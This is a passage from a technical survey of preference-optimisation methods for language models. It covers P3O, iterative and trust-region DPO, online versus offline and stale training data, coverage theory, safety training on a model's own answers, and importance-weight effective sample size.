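P3O's update is derived from the ordinary policy gradient. PPO reduces noise in the gradient estimate by subtracting a value model's prediction of the reward. P3O instead subtracts the reward of a second response to the same prompt, which is an unbiased estimate of the policy's average reward on that prompt and needs no extra model.

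P3O's update depends on the difference between two responses' rewards, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect it. If both rewards rise by 100, P3O's update stays the same, but PPO's value model has to learn the extra 100, and PPO's updates are wrong until it does. The later GRPO applies the same idea to larger groups by subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward. In a group of two, this gives each response half the difference between its reward and the other's.

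Wu and colleagues tried clipping each response's ratio separately and clipping the two jointly. The joint version removes the incentive to move $\log(\pi_\theta(y_1)/\pi_\theta(y_2))$ further once it is a set distance from its value under the snapshot. It gave steadier results and less divergence for the same reward. However, if both responses become half as likely, their ratio does not change and the joint clip has no effect. This is less dangerous here than with stored pairs, because the responses that gained the lost probability will tend to appear in the next batch.

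On summarising Reddit posts, an online version of DPO that used the same reward model as P3O needed 25% more KL divergence to reach the same reward. On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57.0% of the time. Against P3O, DPO won 49.5% of comparisons on the reward model's scores but 45.4% according to GPT-4, which suggests that some of the reward DPO gained by moving further did not reflect better answers. P3O keeps the current policy close to the policy that generated its samples, and a KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model, but the policy can still drift away from the responses used to train the reward model.

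### The proximal point method

Iterative DPO with a moving reference can also count as a proximal method, because its KL penalty measures distance from the previous round's policy. It parallels the proximal point method in mathematics, which minimises a function in stages. Each stage adds a penalty for moving away from an anchor point, and the result of that stage becomes the next anchor.

For example, suppose we minimise $(x-10)^2$, which is lowest at 10, starting from 0 and adding a penalty equal to the squared distance from an anchor. With the anchor at 0, the first stage ends at 5, halfway between the anchor and the minimum. Moving the anchor to 5 makes the second stage end at 7.5, and moving it to 7.5 makes the third end at 8.75. The penalty shortens each step, but the stages still approach 10. If the anchor had stayed at 0, every stage would have ended at 5.

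He, Yuan and Gu (2024) showed in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* that iterative DPO has this form when each round resets the reference. The policy replaces $x$, the function is the negative of the average reward, and the penalty is the KL divergence from the last policy. They also derived a general form of the compounding described earlier, in which each round adds the reward the policy learned from that round's labels.

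People who see the penalty as a way to steady training want this result. Li and colleagues prove that, if the fitting is exact, every such round brings the policy closer in KL divergence to the optimal policy implied by the reward. He and colleagues measure success by the gap in reward between the policy and the best response to each prompt, and do not penalise the policy for moving away from the original model.

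Their own method, APO, tries to get there in fewer rounds by adding momentum. After each round it moves the reference further in the direction the policy has just travelled:

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \hat\pi_{t+1}\left(\frac{\hat\pi_{t+1}}{\hat\pi_t}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\hat\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy that the round produced and $\pi_{t+1}$ the reference for the next. In the two-response example with $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability of A after three exact rounds is 0.986, compared with 0.953 without momentum. In theory, the gap in reward shrinks in proportion to $(1-\alpha)/T$ over $T$ rounds when labels are unlimited.

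Having a finite number of labels adds a second error term, which grows as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Momentum also gives the earliest rounds the most influence. In the same example, the first round's reward counts 1.75 times, the second's 1.5 times and the third's once, so mistakes in the first round's labels would count most.

He and colleagues tested APO on Mistral-7B-Instruct. After three rounds, its length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 31.7%, about 1.8 points higher than iterative DPO's. On the ordinary win rate, APO scored 37.5% after two rounds, nearly matching iterative DPO's 37.7% after three, and its answers were shorter. Saving a round of sampling and labelling is more useful than the small gain in final score.

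*Iterative Preference Optimization with Proximal Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also combines repeated rounds with a proximal penalty. In all such designs, the previous policy generated the new pairs, so penalising divergence from that policy also limits shift within each round. Shift can still grow across rounds. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the result as a self-reinforcing loop, since the model influences both the next round's data and the reference used to measure its progress.

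### TR-DPO: moving the reference on fixed pairs

A developer can also update the reference model without collecting new preference pairs. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduced TR-DPO, which updates the reference during a single DPO run. In the hard version, the current policy replaces the reference every $\tau$ steps. In the soft version, the reference's weights move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the policy's after every step.

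Gorbatovski and colleagues are motivated by the fall in the probability of preferred responses. DPO's loss flattens as the margin widens. Part of its curvature is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.045 at a margin of 3. They suggest that a policy that has started to lose its preferred responses can get stuck there, because the training updates are too weak to reverse the decline. Replacing the reference with the current policy resets every margin to zero and restores the curvature. They acknowledge that this lets the policy move further from the fine-tuned model, but argue that this is harmless if quality improves.

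Their results give some support to that argument. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 18.2% for DPO, 27.3% for the soft version and 27.7% for the hard one. With the instruction-tuned model, whose pairs came from its own responses, the scores were much closer, at 40.3%, 43.5% and 42.8%. The DPO scores came from an earlier publication with the same setup. On smaller Pythia models, GPT-4 also rated TR-DPO higher than DPO at the same large KL divergence from the fine-tuned model. But at 6.9 billion parameters, the soft version lost more comparisons with DPO than it won, on both dialogue and summarisation.

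Resetting the margins also removes a natural limit on DPO's updates, which normally shrink for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. With the soft update at $\alpha = 0.8$, the value used for the Llama models, the reference trails the policy by about a quarter of a step on average. Margins therefore stay near zero, and each pair keeps close to its full starting weight however well the policy has learned it. How far the policy moves then depends much more on the amount of training than on $\beta$.

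In the burn example, resetting the reference would make matters worse. If the policy in the last row of the table became the new reference and trained on the same pair to another margin of 3, water would fall from 9% to 0.5%, and ice would gain still more. Updating the reference had the opposite effect in a small simulation by Gorbatovski and colleagues, where responses outside the data became less likely, though they became more likely under DPO. The outcome depends on how the model's features link labelled responses to unlabelled ones, and a reference that is updated to match the policy no longer gives the unlabelled ones their original probabilities.

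## Whether fresh samples help beyond better coverage

On-policy RLHF and iterative DPO both use compute to generate new samples, and their advocates disagree about why this helps. Some hold that freshness itself matters because a policy learns best from its current outputs, so no fixed dataset can replace sampling during training. Others hold that fresh samples help only by improving coverage of the responses the target policy would give, so a fixed dataset with the same responses would work just as well. If they are right, developers could build such a dataset once and reuse it.

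### The same loss on stored and fresh pairs

Comparing PPO with DPO can't show whether fresh samples help beyond better coverage, because the two methods differ in their losses as well as their data. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss, IPO, for both online and offline data. IPO is a relative of DPO that pulls each pair's margin towards a fixed target instead of always rewarding a wider one.

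All the models came from T5X, Google's software for training its T5 language models. A "golden" model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human judges and relabelled four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chat Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers.

The offline run trained a policy of 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs. The online run first trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs. The policy then sampled new pairs at every step, and the preference model labelled them. Both runs relied on the same golden labels, so the online run had no extra information about the judge's preferences.

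Tang and colleagues compared the win rates of online and offline methods at equal KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, using the golden model as judge. In both kinds of run, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from the fine-tuned model, then fell through over-optimisation. The online policies were generally better at the same divergence, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, most clearly on summarisation and helpfulness. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap, because their results came from a search over many settings and the online results from just one. However, the comparison doesn't account for computing time, and the online runs used more of it.

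### Shuffling the online data

To test whether coverage explained the gap, Tang and colleagues saved every pair and its label from the online run. Training offline on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. They then trained a new policy on the same pairs in shuffled order, so only the order of the data changed.

The online run produced 32 pairs per step for 4,000 steps, or 128,000 pairs in total. In the original order, all 32 pairs in a batch come from the current policy. After shuffling, a batch contains on average fewer than one pair from any given stretch of 100 steps. Early in training, the policy may therefore have to learn from pairs of answers that only a late policy would write.

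On three of the four datasets, training on the shuffled pairs did little better than training on the original offline pairs, but on Chat Arena it came close to the online result. A light shuffle did no harm, so the samples don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

This is the best evidence that freshness matters in itself, but two further results limit it. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with ordinary supervised training on the better response of each pair, training on the shuffled data closely matched the online run. The gap between online training and training on shuffled data also narrowed on two of the three tasks they tested as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The order of the data therefore seems to matter most for small models trained on contrasts between two responses.

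### Why excellent answers can make poor training pairs

Tang and colleagues built a fixed dataset of response pairs generated by the final online policy and labelled by the golden model. Offline training on it improved the fine-tuned model only slightly, although the policy that generated the pairs had a very high win rate. This suggests that fresh samples don't help only by containing good responses.

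A result in Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to explain this. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of preferred responses in the data and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and suppose that the two are independent. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

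If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the reference cancels and the policy learns $\pi_w$, the distribution of preferred responses. If the preferred and rejected responses both come from the same strong policy, the ratio of their probabilities stays near 1 for most responses, and the learned policy stays near the reference. For example, training on pairs that compare running cool water on a burn for ten minutes and for twenty does not directly teach the policy to stop recommending butter for burns.

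The formula also fits Pan and colleagues' experiments, in which improving the preferred responses consistently improved the model, while improving the rejected ones made little difference. Tang and colleagues found something similar with IPO. Pairing an answer from the fine-tuned model, which the model being trained was already likely to write, with one from the online policy at step 800 worked much better than pairing answers from steps 800 and 4,000.

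Tang and colleagues also checked whether offline policies did worse because they had learned the judge's preferences less accurately. When responses were ranked by the policies' implicit rewards, the offline policies ranked 60–70% of the stored pairs correctly. The online policies ranked about half or fewer correctly, yet wrote better answers. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little relation to win rate. The burn example from the discussion of DPO shows how a policy can rank stored pairs well and still give bad answers. That policy ranked water above butter more and more firmly while it came to recommend ice. A developer who monitors only accuracy on stored pairs would miss such a failure. The preference model in the online runs was a better classifier than the policies, though its accuracy also fell as the policy changed.

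### What the coverage theorem proves

The theoretical case for coverage has become much more precise since then. Kim and colleagues, whose definition of coverage appeared earlier, proved in January 2026 how many labelled pairs each kind of training needs. Their policies can change only by reweighting a fixed list of features $\phi$:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}.$$

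The original model $\pi_0$ has $\theta = 0$, and training has to find the weights $\theta^*$ of the target policy. Three quantities determine how hard this is:

- $R$ is the greatest distance that $\theta^*$ may lie from zero.
- $\varepsilon$ is the error that the developer will accept in the learned weights.
- $C$ measures how poor the coverage can be. It compares how much the target's responses and the sampler's responses vary, in the direction of feature space where the sampler does worst, for the worst sampler within distance $R$ of the target.

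The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that labels reflect the true preferences, and that some allowed $\theta$ gives the target policy exactly. Each round must minimise the DPO loss exactly, with the original model as the reference. The milder conditions are that the target's responses vary at least a little in every direction of feature space, that coverage improves fairly smoothly as the policy approaches the target, and that the KL weight $\beta$ is about $1/R$, which keeps the rewards bounded.

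In the worst case, any method that samples only from the original model then needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. On-policy DPO needs batches of about $\max(C, R^2/\varepsilon^2)$ pairs and about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds. With $C = 1000$ and $R = 5$, and ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic terms, the numbers are:

| Accepted error $\varepsilon$ | Offline pairs | On-policy batch | Rounds | On-policy total |
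|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 2,500 | 3.9 | 9,800 |
| 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 250,000 | 6.2 | 1,550,000 |

At an error of 0.1, offline learning needs 100,000 pairs and on-policy DPO about 10,000. Offline learning needs more because it draws every pair from the same sampler with poor coverage, so $C$ multiplies the number of pairs needed for a given precision. Poor coverage slows on-policy DPO mainly at the start. The first batch moves the policy closer to the target, so the new policy's responses vary in more of the directions that matter and each pair in the next batch is more informative. For this reason, Kim and colleagues suggest using large batches early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the aim is precision.

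On-policy sampling doesn't reduce the number of pairs needed at an error of 1, where about 1,000 pairs are enough for either method, or when the original model already covers the target well. For example, with $C = 25$ and an error of 0.1, offline learning would need only about 2,500 pairs, the size of a single on-policy batch. If a fixed dataset comes from another source, its own coverage replaces $C$ in the offline bound. So in this theory, a fixed dataset is worse than fresh samples only to the extent that its coverage is poor.

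Kim and colleagues take this further with a sampler that draws half its responses from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which developers can compute before training. The fixed half follows an optimal design, a choice of examples that minimises the largest uncertainty about any response. With this sampler, two rounds are enough, and the number of features replaces $C$ in the bound. The fixed half ensures that the first round ends at a policy with good coverage, and the fresh half of the second round then provides accurate preference estimates for the responses that policy is likely to produce.

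This supports the coverage view, since well-chosen old data can provide most of the benefit of many rounds of fresh sampling. But half of the samples are still fresh, and the design isn't practical for a language model in its current form because it requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses to every prompt.

### Language model tests of the theory

Kim and colleagues tested ordinary on-policy DPO on two tasks. On Reddit summaries, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters trained for five rounds on new responses labelled by a larger reward model. The comparison run made five passes over the first round's data. On average over five repetitions, the on-policy run kept improving, while the comparison run levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

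The general chat experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct described earlier also included off-policy runs. DPO reached a length-controlled score of 45.4% on AlpacaEval after three rounds of new responses, against 41.3% after three passes over the first batch. The benefit again depended on the loss and was larger with REBEL, which scored 42.9% after five rounds of new responses and 33.9% after five passes over old data. On six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, new responses made little difference to DPO, and the off-policy version scored slightly higher on three of them.

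These results match the theory's predictions but don't isolate the effect of fresh samples. The on-policy runs used new responses in every round, so they also trained on three or five times as many different labelled pairs. A fairer comparison would sample the same number of responses from the original model. Rashidinejad and Tian's experiment, described earlier, came close to this, and a single run on all the prompts did about as well as three rounds of training, or better.

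In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) start from the problem in the burn example, that the DPO loss leaves responses outside the data undetermined. They prove, in a simplified model whose responses are single numbers, that choosing the best of several samples strengthens the training signal while the policy is far from the target. The benefit is less clear near the target, because the loss becomes flatter and each pair gives less information about the right answer.

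The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. When the preferred responses in a public dataset were replaced with the model's own best samples, the resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original data. A second stage, using samples from the improved model, won 52.1% against the first stage and 58.6% against the original. Better samples helped, but the second stage's win rate over the first was only about two points above an even split. The fresh samples were also of higher quality, so the gains could reflect either freshness or quality.

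### When a model's own answers are poor data

Fresh samples can only be as good as the policy that writes them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO for two iterations, using either stored responses from the UltraFeedback dataset or the model's own. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled everything. The table gives length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.0:

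| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stored | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Stored, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama did best throughout when trained on its own responses. Zephyr started with no preference training, and in the first iteration stored responses improved it more than twice as much as its own did. After that, its own responses worked far better. Phi-2 did slightly better with stored data in every case, although its scores were so low that the differences may be noise.

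Sun and colleagues conclude that alignment has two stages. A weak model first needs diverse responses to learn what people prefer, and once it can write good answers, it benefits more from high-quality ones. To determine a model's stage, they used the preference model to compare its responses with the stored ones. Llama's own responses won 62% of the time, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After Zephyr had trained on stored data, its responses won 66% of the time. The test identified the better data source in eight of nine cases. The exception was Zephyr after one iteration of training on its own responses. Its new responses won 58% of comparisons, but training on them improved the model less than training on stored data did.

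A further control by Sun and colleagues helps separate freshness from quality. They trained Zephyr on responses written by Llama, which are good but not Zephyr's own. In the first iteration, these worked no better than Zephyr's own responses. In the second, which followed training on stored data, they raised the length-controlled score to 29.3%, compared with 23.8% for more stored data and 33.3% for Zephyr's own responses. Llama's responses therefore provided more than half of the apparent benefit of on-policy data. They provided all of it on the ordinary win rate, which was 37.0% with Llama's responses and 36.9% with Zephyr's own.

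### Mixing stored and fresh responses

If coverage is what matters, combining two sources of responses should work better than using either alone. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) kept the DPO loss and the number of pairs fixed and varied only the source of the responses. They used "on-policy" in its looser sense, for responses from the initial model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on the model's own pairs scored 5.7 points higher than training on stored pairs on AlpacaEval's mathematics prompts, and 7.0 points higher on coding. Training on stored pairs scored 2.9 points higher on creative writing and 3.3 points higher on personal recommendations.

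Mathematics problems usually have one right answer, and a model can learn from comparing its own successes with its own failures. In creative writing there are many good answers, and a single model's samples may show only a few of them. These differences almost cancelled out in the overall length-controlled scores after training on UltraFeedback prompts:

| Training method | Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
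|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.5 | 24.4 |
| Stored pairs | 14.2 | 27.9 |
| Own pairs | 15.2 | 27.3 |
| Stored pairs, KL penalty on fresh samples (HyPO) | 18.1 | 27.9 |
| Equal mix of stored and own pairs | 20.6 | 29.4 |

The equal mix was best for both models. *AIR* (2025) found a similar pattern when it mixed sources within each pair. Pairing one of the Tulu model's own responses with one from another model scored 1.4 points higher than using only external responses and 2.6 points higher than using only the model's own. These results are hard to explain if only freshness matters, because replacing half of a model's own data with older text from other models should then make results worse.

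New samples can also help without any labels. HyPO, a method that Song and colleagues proposed in their work on coverage, runs DPO on stored pairs but samples from the current policy to compute the KL penalty. Those samples show where the policy now puts its probability, which the stored pairs cannot do. HyPO raised the Tulu model's score by almost four points. It made no difference to Llama with UltraFeedback but added more than two points with another dataset, HelpSteer2.

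### Safety training on a model's own answers

In safety training, who writes the responses matters much more. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, fine-tuned six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and then trained each with DPO on 10,000 prompts related to safety. They varied the source of the pairs and tested the models on 100 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests to which GPT-4o judged the response fully harmful:

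| Model | Own best vs own worst | GPT-4o preferred, own rejected | Best vs worst from 11 models | Original human-labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 53 | 25 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 56 | 30 | 27 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3 | 52 | 5 | 25 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27 | 66 | 30 | 35 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29 | 66 | 39 | 41 |

A stronger model's answers made the worst training data, even though developers often use them as preferred responses. With only 100 test requests, a difference such as 27% against 30% could easily be chance, but gaps of 30 to 50 points are far too large for that. On general tasks, the same data sources gave almost identical results.

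Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to style. A simple classifier could distinguish GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell close to zero within a few steps. The model could reduce the loss by learning how GPT-4o writes, without learning what makes an answer safe. This shortcut is mostly unavailable when the same model writes both responses. Matching the length, format or relevance of the two responses didn't solve the problem, so the exact cue is unknown. The result also depends on how harm is measured. When the researchers instead counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, the mixed pool of 11 models did at least as well as self-generated pairs on all six models.

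The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about refusals in a small commercial-scale model. The fine-tuned model was very unlikely to generate the human-written refusals, and training towards them reportedly made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. The developers instead used a system prompt to make the model write its own refusals, which avoided both problems.

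These comparisons vary who wrote the responses, but all use fixed datasets, so they favour self-generated data without showing that it needs to be renewed. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing renewal. It compares training on a stronger model's safe answers, on a fixed set of the model's own answers, and on responses sampled afresh during training. In the last design, called OPSA, a frozen copy of the model receives extra safety instructions and acts as a teacher. For each token the student writes, the loss pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

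OPSA gave the best balance of safety and reasoning ability across five models. The gains were largest on small models, at 8.9 points with 1.5 billion parameters and 5.5 points with 0.6 billion. This is probably because the decision to refuse comes early in a response. The teacher and the untrained student disagreed most in the first ten tokens, especially on openings such as "Sure". A student trained on its own samples is corrected just after it starts to comply. A fixed set of refusals contains no such openings, so training on it doesn't teach the model to recover from them.

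However, OPSA also changed the loss. The fixed self-generated answers were used for ordinary supervised training, which weights every token equally, so some of OPSA's gain may come from its more detailed signal. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) makes a closer comparison, distilling from the same safety-trained teacher on either the student's responses or the teacher's. The student's responses worked better. Neither study uses preference pairs, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO.

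### Where theory and experiment agree

In both theory and experiment, a poor starting model limits what fresh samples can do. Kim and colleagues' on-policy bound still requires about $C$ pairs in the first batch, because the original model has to produce some informative responses before coverage can improve. Zephyr's first iteration showed the same limit in practice, and stored responses from other models helped overcome it. The success of mixed data also fits the theorem's half-fixed sampler, which combines broad coverage from outside with detail from the current policy.

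The theorem implies that shuffled data should have worked as well as ordered data in the shuffling test, because it assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of its loss, and that minimum doesn't depend on the order of the pairs. On three of four datasets, the shuffled data did worse. The difference must come from something the theorem leaves out, most likely that real training takes a limited number of small steps and that each step on one pair also changes the probabilities of other responses. Early steps on pairs far from the policy's own output can then push the policy in directions that later steps don't undo.

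That explanation fits the smaller gap for larger models and the close match under supervised training, which doesn't directly lower the probability of any response. It suggests that most of the value of fresh samples comes from coverage, and that the rest depends on the loss and the model. Tang and colleagues used small policies from an older model family, so their results don't show how much order matters for current models.

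## How old the training samples may be

If most of the value of fresh samples comes from coverage, a policy should be able to learn for a while from samples that are slightly out of date. That would save time, because the system would not have to stop and generate new responses after every update. Whether a sample is still useful depends on its age, the loss and the learning rate.

### One scale from online to offline

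Fully online training, iterative DPO and offline DPO differ in how often they replace the model that generates responses with the current model. Let $s$ be the number of training updates between replacements. Online training has $s = 1$. In iterative DPO, $s$ is the number of updates in a round, which is about 310 for a round of 20,000 pairs with 64 pairs per update. Offline DPO on the initial model's responses never replaces the model that generates them, so $s$ is infinite.

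The staleness of a sample is the number of updates between the model that produced it and the model that learns from it. When samples are renewed every $s$ updates, staleness rises from 0 to $s-1$ and then returns to 0, so it measures the shift within a round in updates. In asynchronous systems, the delay is roughly constant. "Ten updates" can therefore mean an average staleness of 4.5 with periodic renewal and close to 10 in an asynchronous system.

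Tang and colleagues' shuffling test gave an early sign of how much staleness training can tolerate. A light shuffle did no harm, but performance eventually fell substantially as they shuffled the pairs more thoroughly. Shuffling differs slightly from delay because it also trains the policy on pairs that a later version of it generated, which no real system could supply.

### How different losses respond to delay

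*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) varied the delay between generating responses and training on them, using Pythia models that were learning to summarise Reddit posts. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model provided labels in place of human judges, and a smaller reward model trained on those labels scored the responses during training. The policy generated $N$ mini-batches of 512 responses at a time and was then updated once on each. Training lasted 256 updates, so with $N = 64$ the policy generated responses only four times.

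PPO worked best at $N = 1$, was almost as good at $N = 2$, and got worse as $N$ rose further. But every setting lay on the same curve of win rate against divergence from the fine-tuned model, so older samples slowed PPO's progress without increasing the divergence needed to reach a given win rate.

Online DPO samples two responses from the policy, ranks them with the reward model and applies the DPO loss. It tolerated old samples best. At $N = 4$ it reached a higher win rate than PPO with less divergence, and at $N = 64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. RLOO, a version of PPO without a value model, and supervised training on the better of two responses both declined much as PPO did. The supervised method also samples two responses, so having a second response can't fully explain online DPO's tolerance. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the contrast between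 the two responses helps.

A more specific explanation is that the losses differ in whether their minimum depends on the model that generated the samples. Samples from an older policy bias a policy gradient unless the update corrects for them. Supervised training on the better response in each pair teaches the model to imitate the better of the older policy's responses. The DPO loss has the same minimum whichever model generated the pairs, provided that they cover the target well and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Training on old pairs may take longer to reach that minimum.

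Larger policies were also more tolerant of old samples. At 2.8 billion parameters, even the run with $N = 64$ ended close to the best result, while at 410 million the runs with $N = 16$ and $N = 32$ fell well short. A larger reward model reduced over-optimisation but did not make the policy more tolerant.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then built a system that generates one batch while training on the previous one, a delay of one update. They used it with online DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chatbot, whose answers were scored by a reward model trained on GPT-4o's preferences. The delayed and undelayed versions both beat human-written answers 57.2% of the time, and the delayed one took 38% less time to train. On grade-school mathematics, where a program checked the answers, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% with the delay and 52.2% without it, and training took 41% less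 time. The paper reports this second run as 68% faster because it compares training speeds there, whereas it compares training times for the chatbot.

### Semi-online DPO

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested delays between one update and a complete round. In semi-online DPO, the system copies the policy's weights to the generating model every $s$ updates. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks, comparing offline DPO, semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO. They ran GRPO only at $s = 1$, so they didn't measure how delay affects it.

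For mathematics, they used problems from the NuminaMath collection and a program that compared each final answer with the known one. Each training pair matched a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. The table gives accuracy on three sets of test problems, averaged over 50 attempts at each problem:

| Training | $s$ | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
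| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Renewing the samples every 100 updates worked as well as renewing them after every update. The standard errors are above one point on Math500 and about five on AMC23, so the differences among the last four rows could easily be noise.

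For general instructions, they took 1,000 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Athene-RM-8B, a learned reward model, scored the responses, and each pair matched the best with the worst. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval, with length control, and on Arena-Hard:

| Training | $s$ | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
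|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | – | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

(The published table has the headings of its two middle columns the wrong way round. The arrangement here agrees with another table in the paper that repeats some of the scores.)

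On AlpacaEval with the older judge, training with renewal every 10 updates scored 28 points higher than offline training, and fully online training scored another 1.5 points higher. The longer interval did clearly worse only on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, scoring 43.0 at $s = 10$ against 50.4 at $s = 1$. Lanchantin and colleagues found $s = 100$ too unstable on this task. With 32 prompts per update, 100 updates would go through the 1,000 prompts about three times.

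Offline DPO differs from online and semi-online DPO in more than delay. In the mathematics runs, online and semi-online DPO also updated the reference model, which lets the policy move further from its starting point, while offline DPO kept the original reference. The instruction runs all kept a fixed reference, so they give the cleaner comparison. But a full run of 1,500 updates would pass over the prompts 48 times. On each pass, the offline run could train only on its stored responses, while the online run generated new ones. Some of the 28 points may therefore come from having more responses rather than newer ones.

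### Effective sample size

Research on longer delays has concentrated on GRPO and related policy-gradient methods, which usually correct for old samples with importance sampling. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, argue that training fails when a few of the importance weights become so large that they dominate the update. They track this with the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

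where $w_i$ is the weight of response $i$. It estimates how many equally weighted responses would give an equally precise update. Three batches of eight responses, each with weights that add up to 8, show how it behaves:

| Weights | Sum of squares | ESS | Share of the heaviest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 8 | 13% |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 9 | 7.1 | 19% |
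| 6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 36.74 | 1.7 | 75% |

In the last row, the system has paid to generate eight responses but learns about as much as it would from two.

Even small changes in the policy can greatly reduce the effective sample size, because a response's importance weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. If the logarithm of the weight roughly follows a normal distribution, the effective sample size is about $e^{-2D}$ times the batch size, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the sampling policy and the current one over a whole response. The effective sample size is then 82% of the batch at 0.1 nats, 14% at 1 nat and less than 2% at 2 nats. In a 1,000-token response, an average divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat.

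Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with a delay of ten updates, capping each response's weight at 8. The effective sample size shrank gradually and then collapsed. The divergence between the two policies jumped and accuracy dropped sharply. They saw the same sequence on grade-school problems and on an arithmetic puzzle. By the formula above, effective sample size and divergence are closely related, so a fall in effective sample size before divergence rises is a useful warning but weak evidence of what causes the collapse.

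Better evidence comes from acting on the warning. Their method, VCPO, multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the effective share of the batch, relative to the share in a fresh batch. If a fresh batch were fully effective, the last row of the table would cut the learning rate to 47% of its normal value. VCPO also changes the baseline that it subtracts from every reward $R_i$ to reduce noise:

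$$b = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2 \lVert g_i\rVert^2 R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2 \lVert g_i\rVert^2},$$

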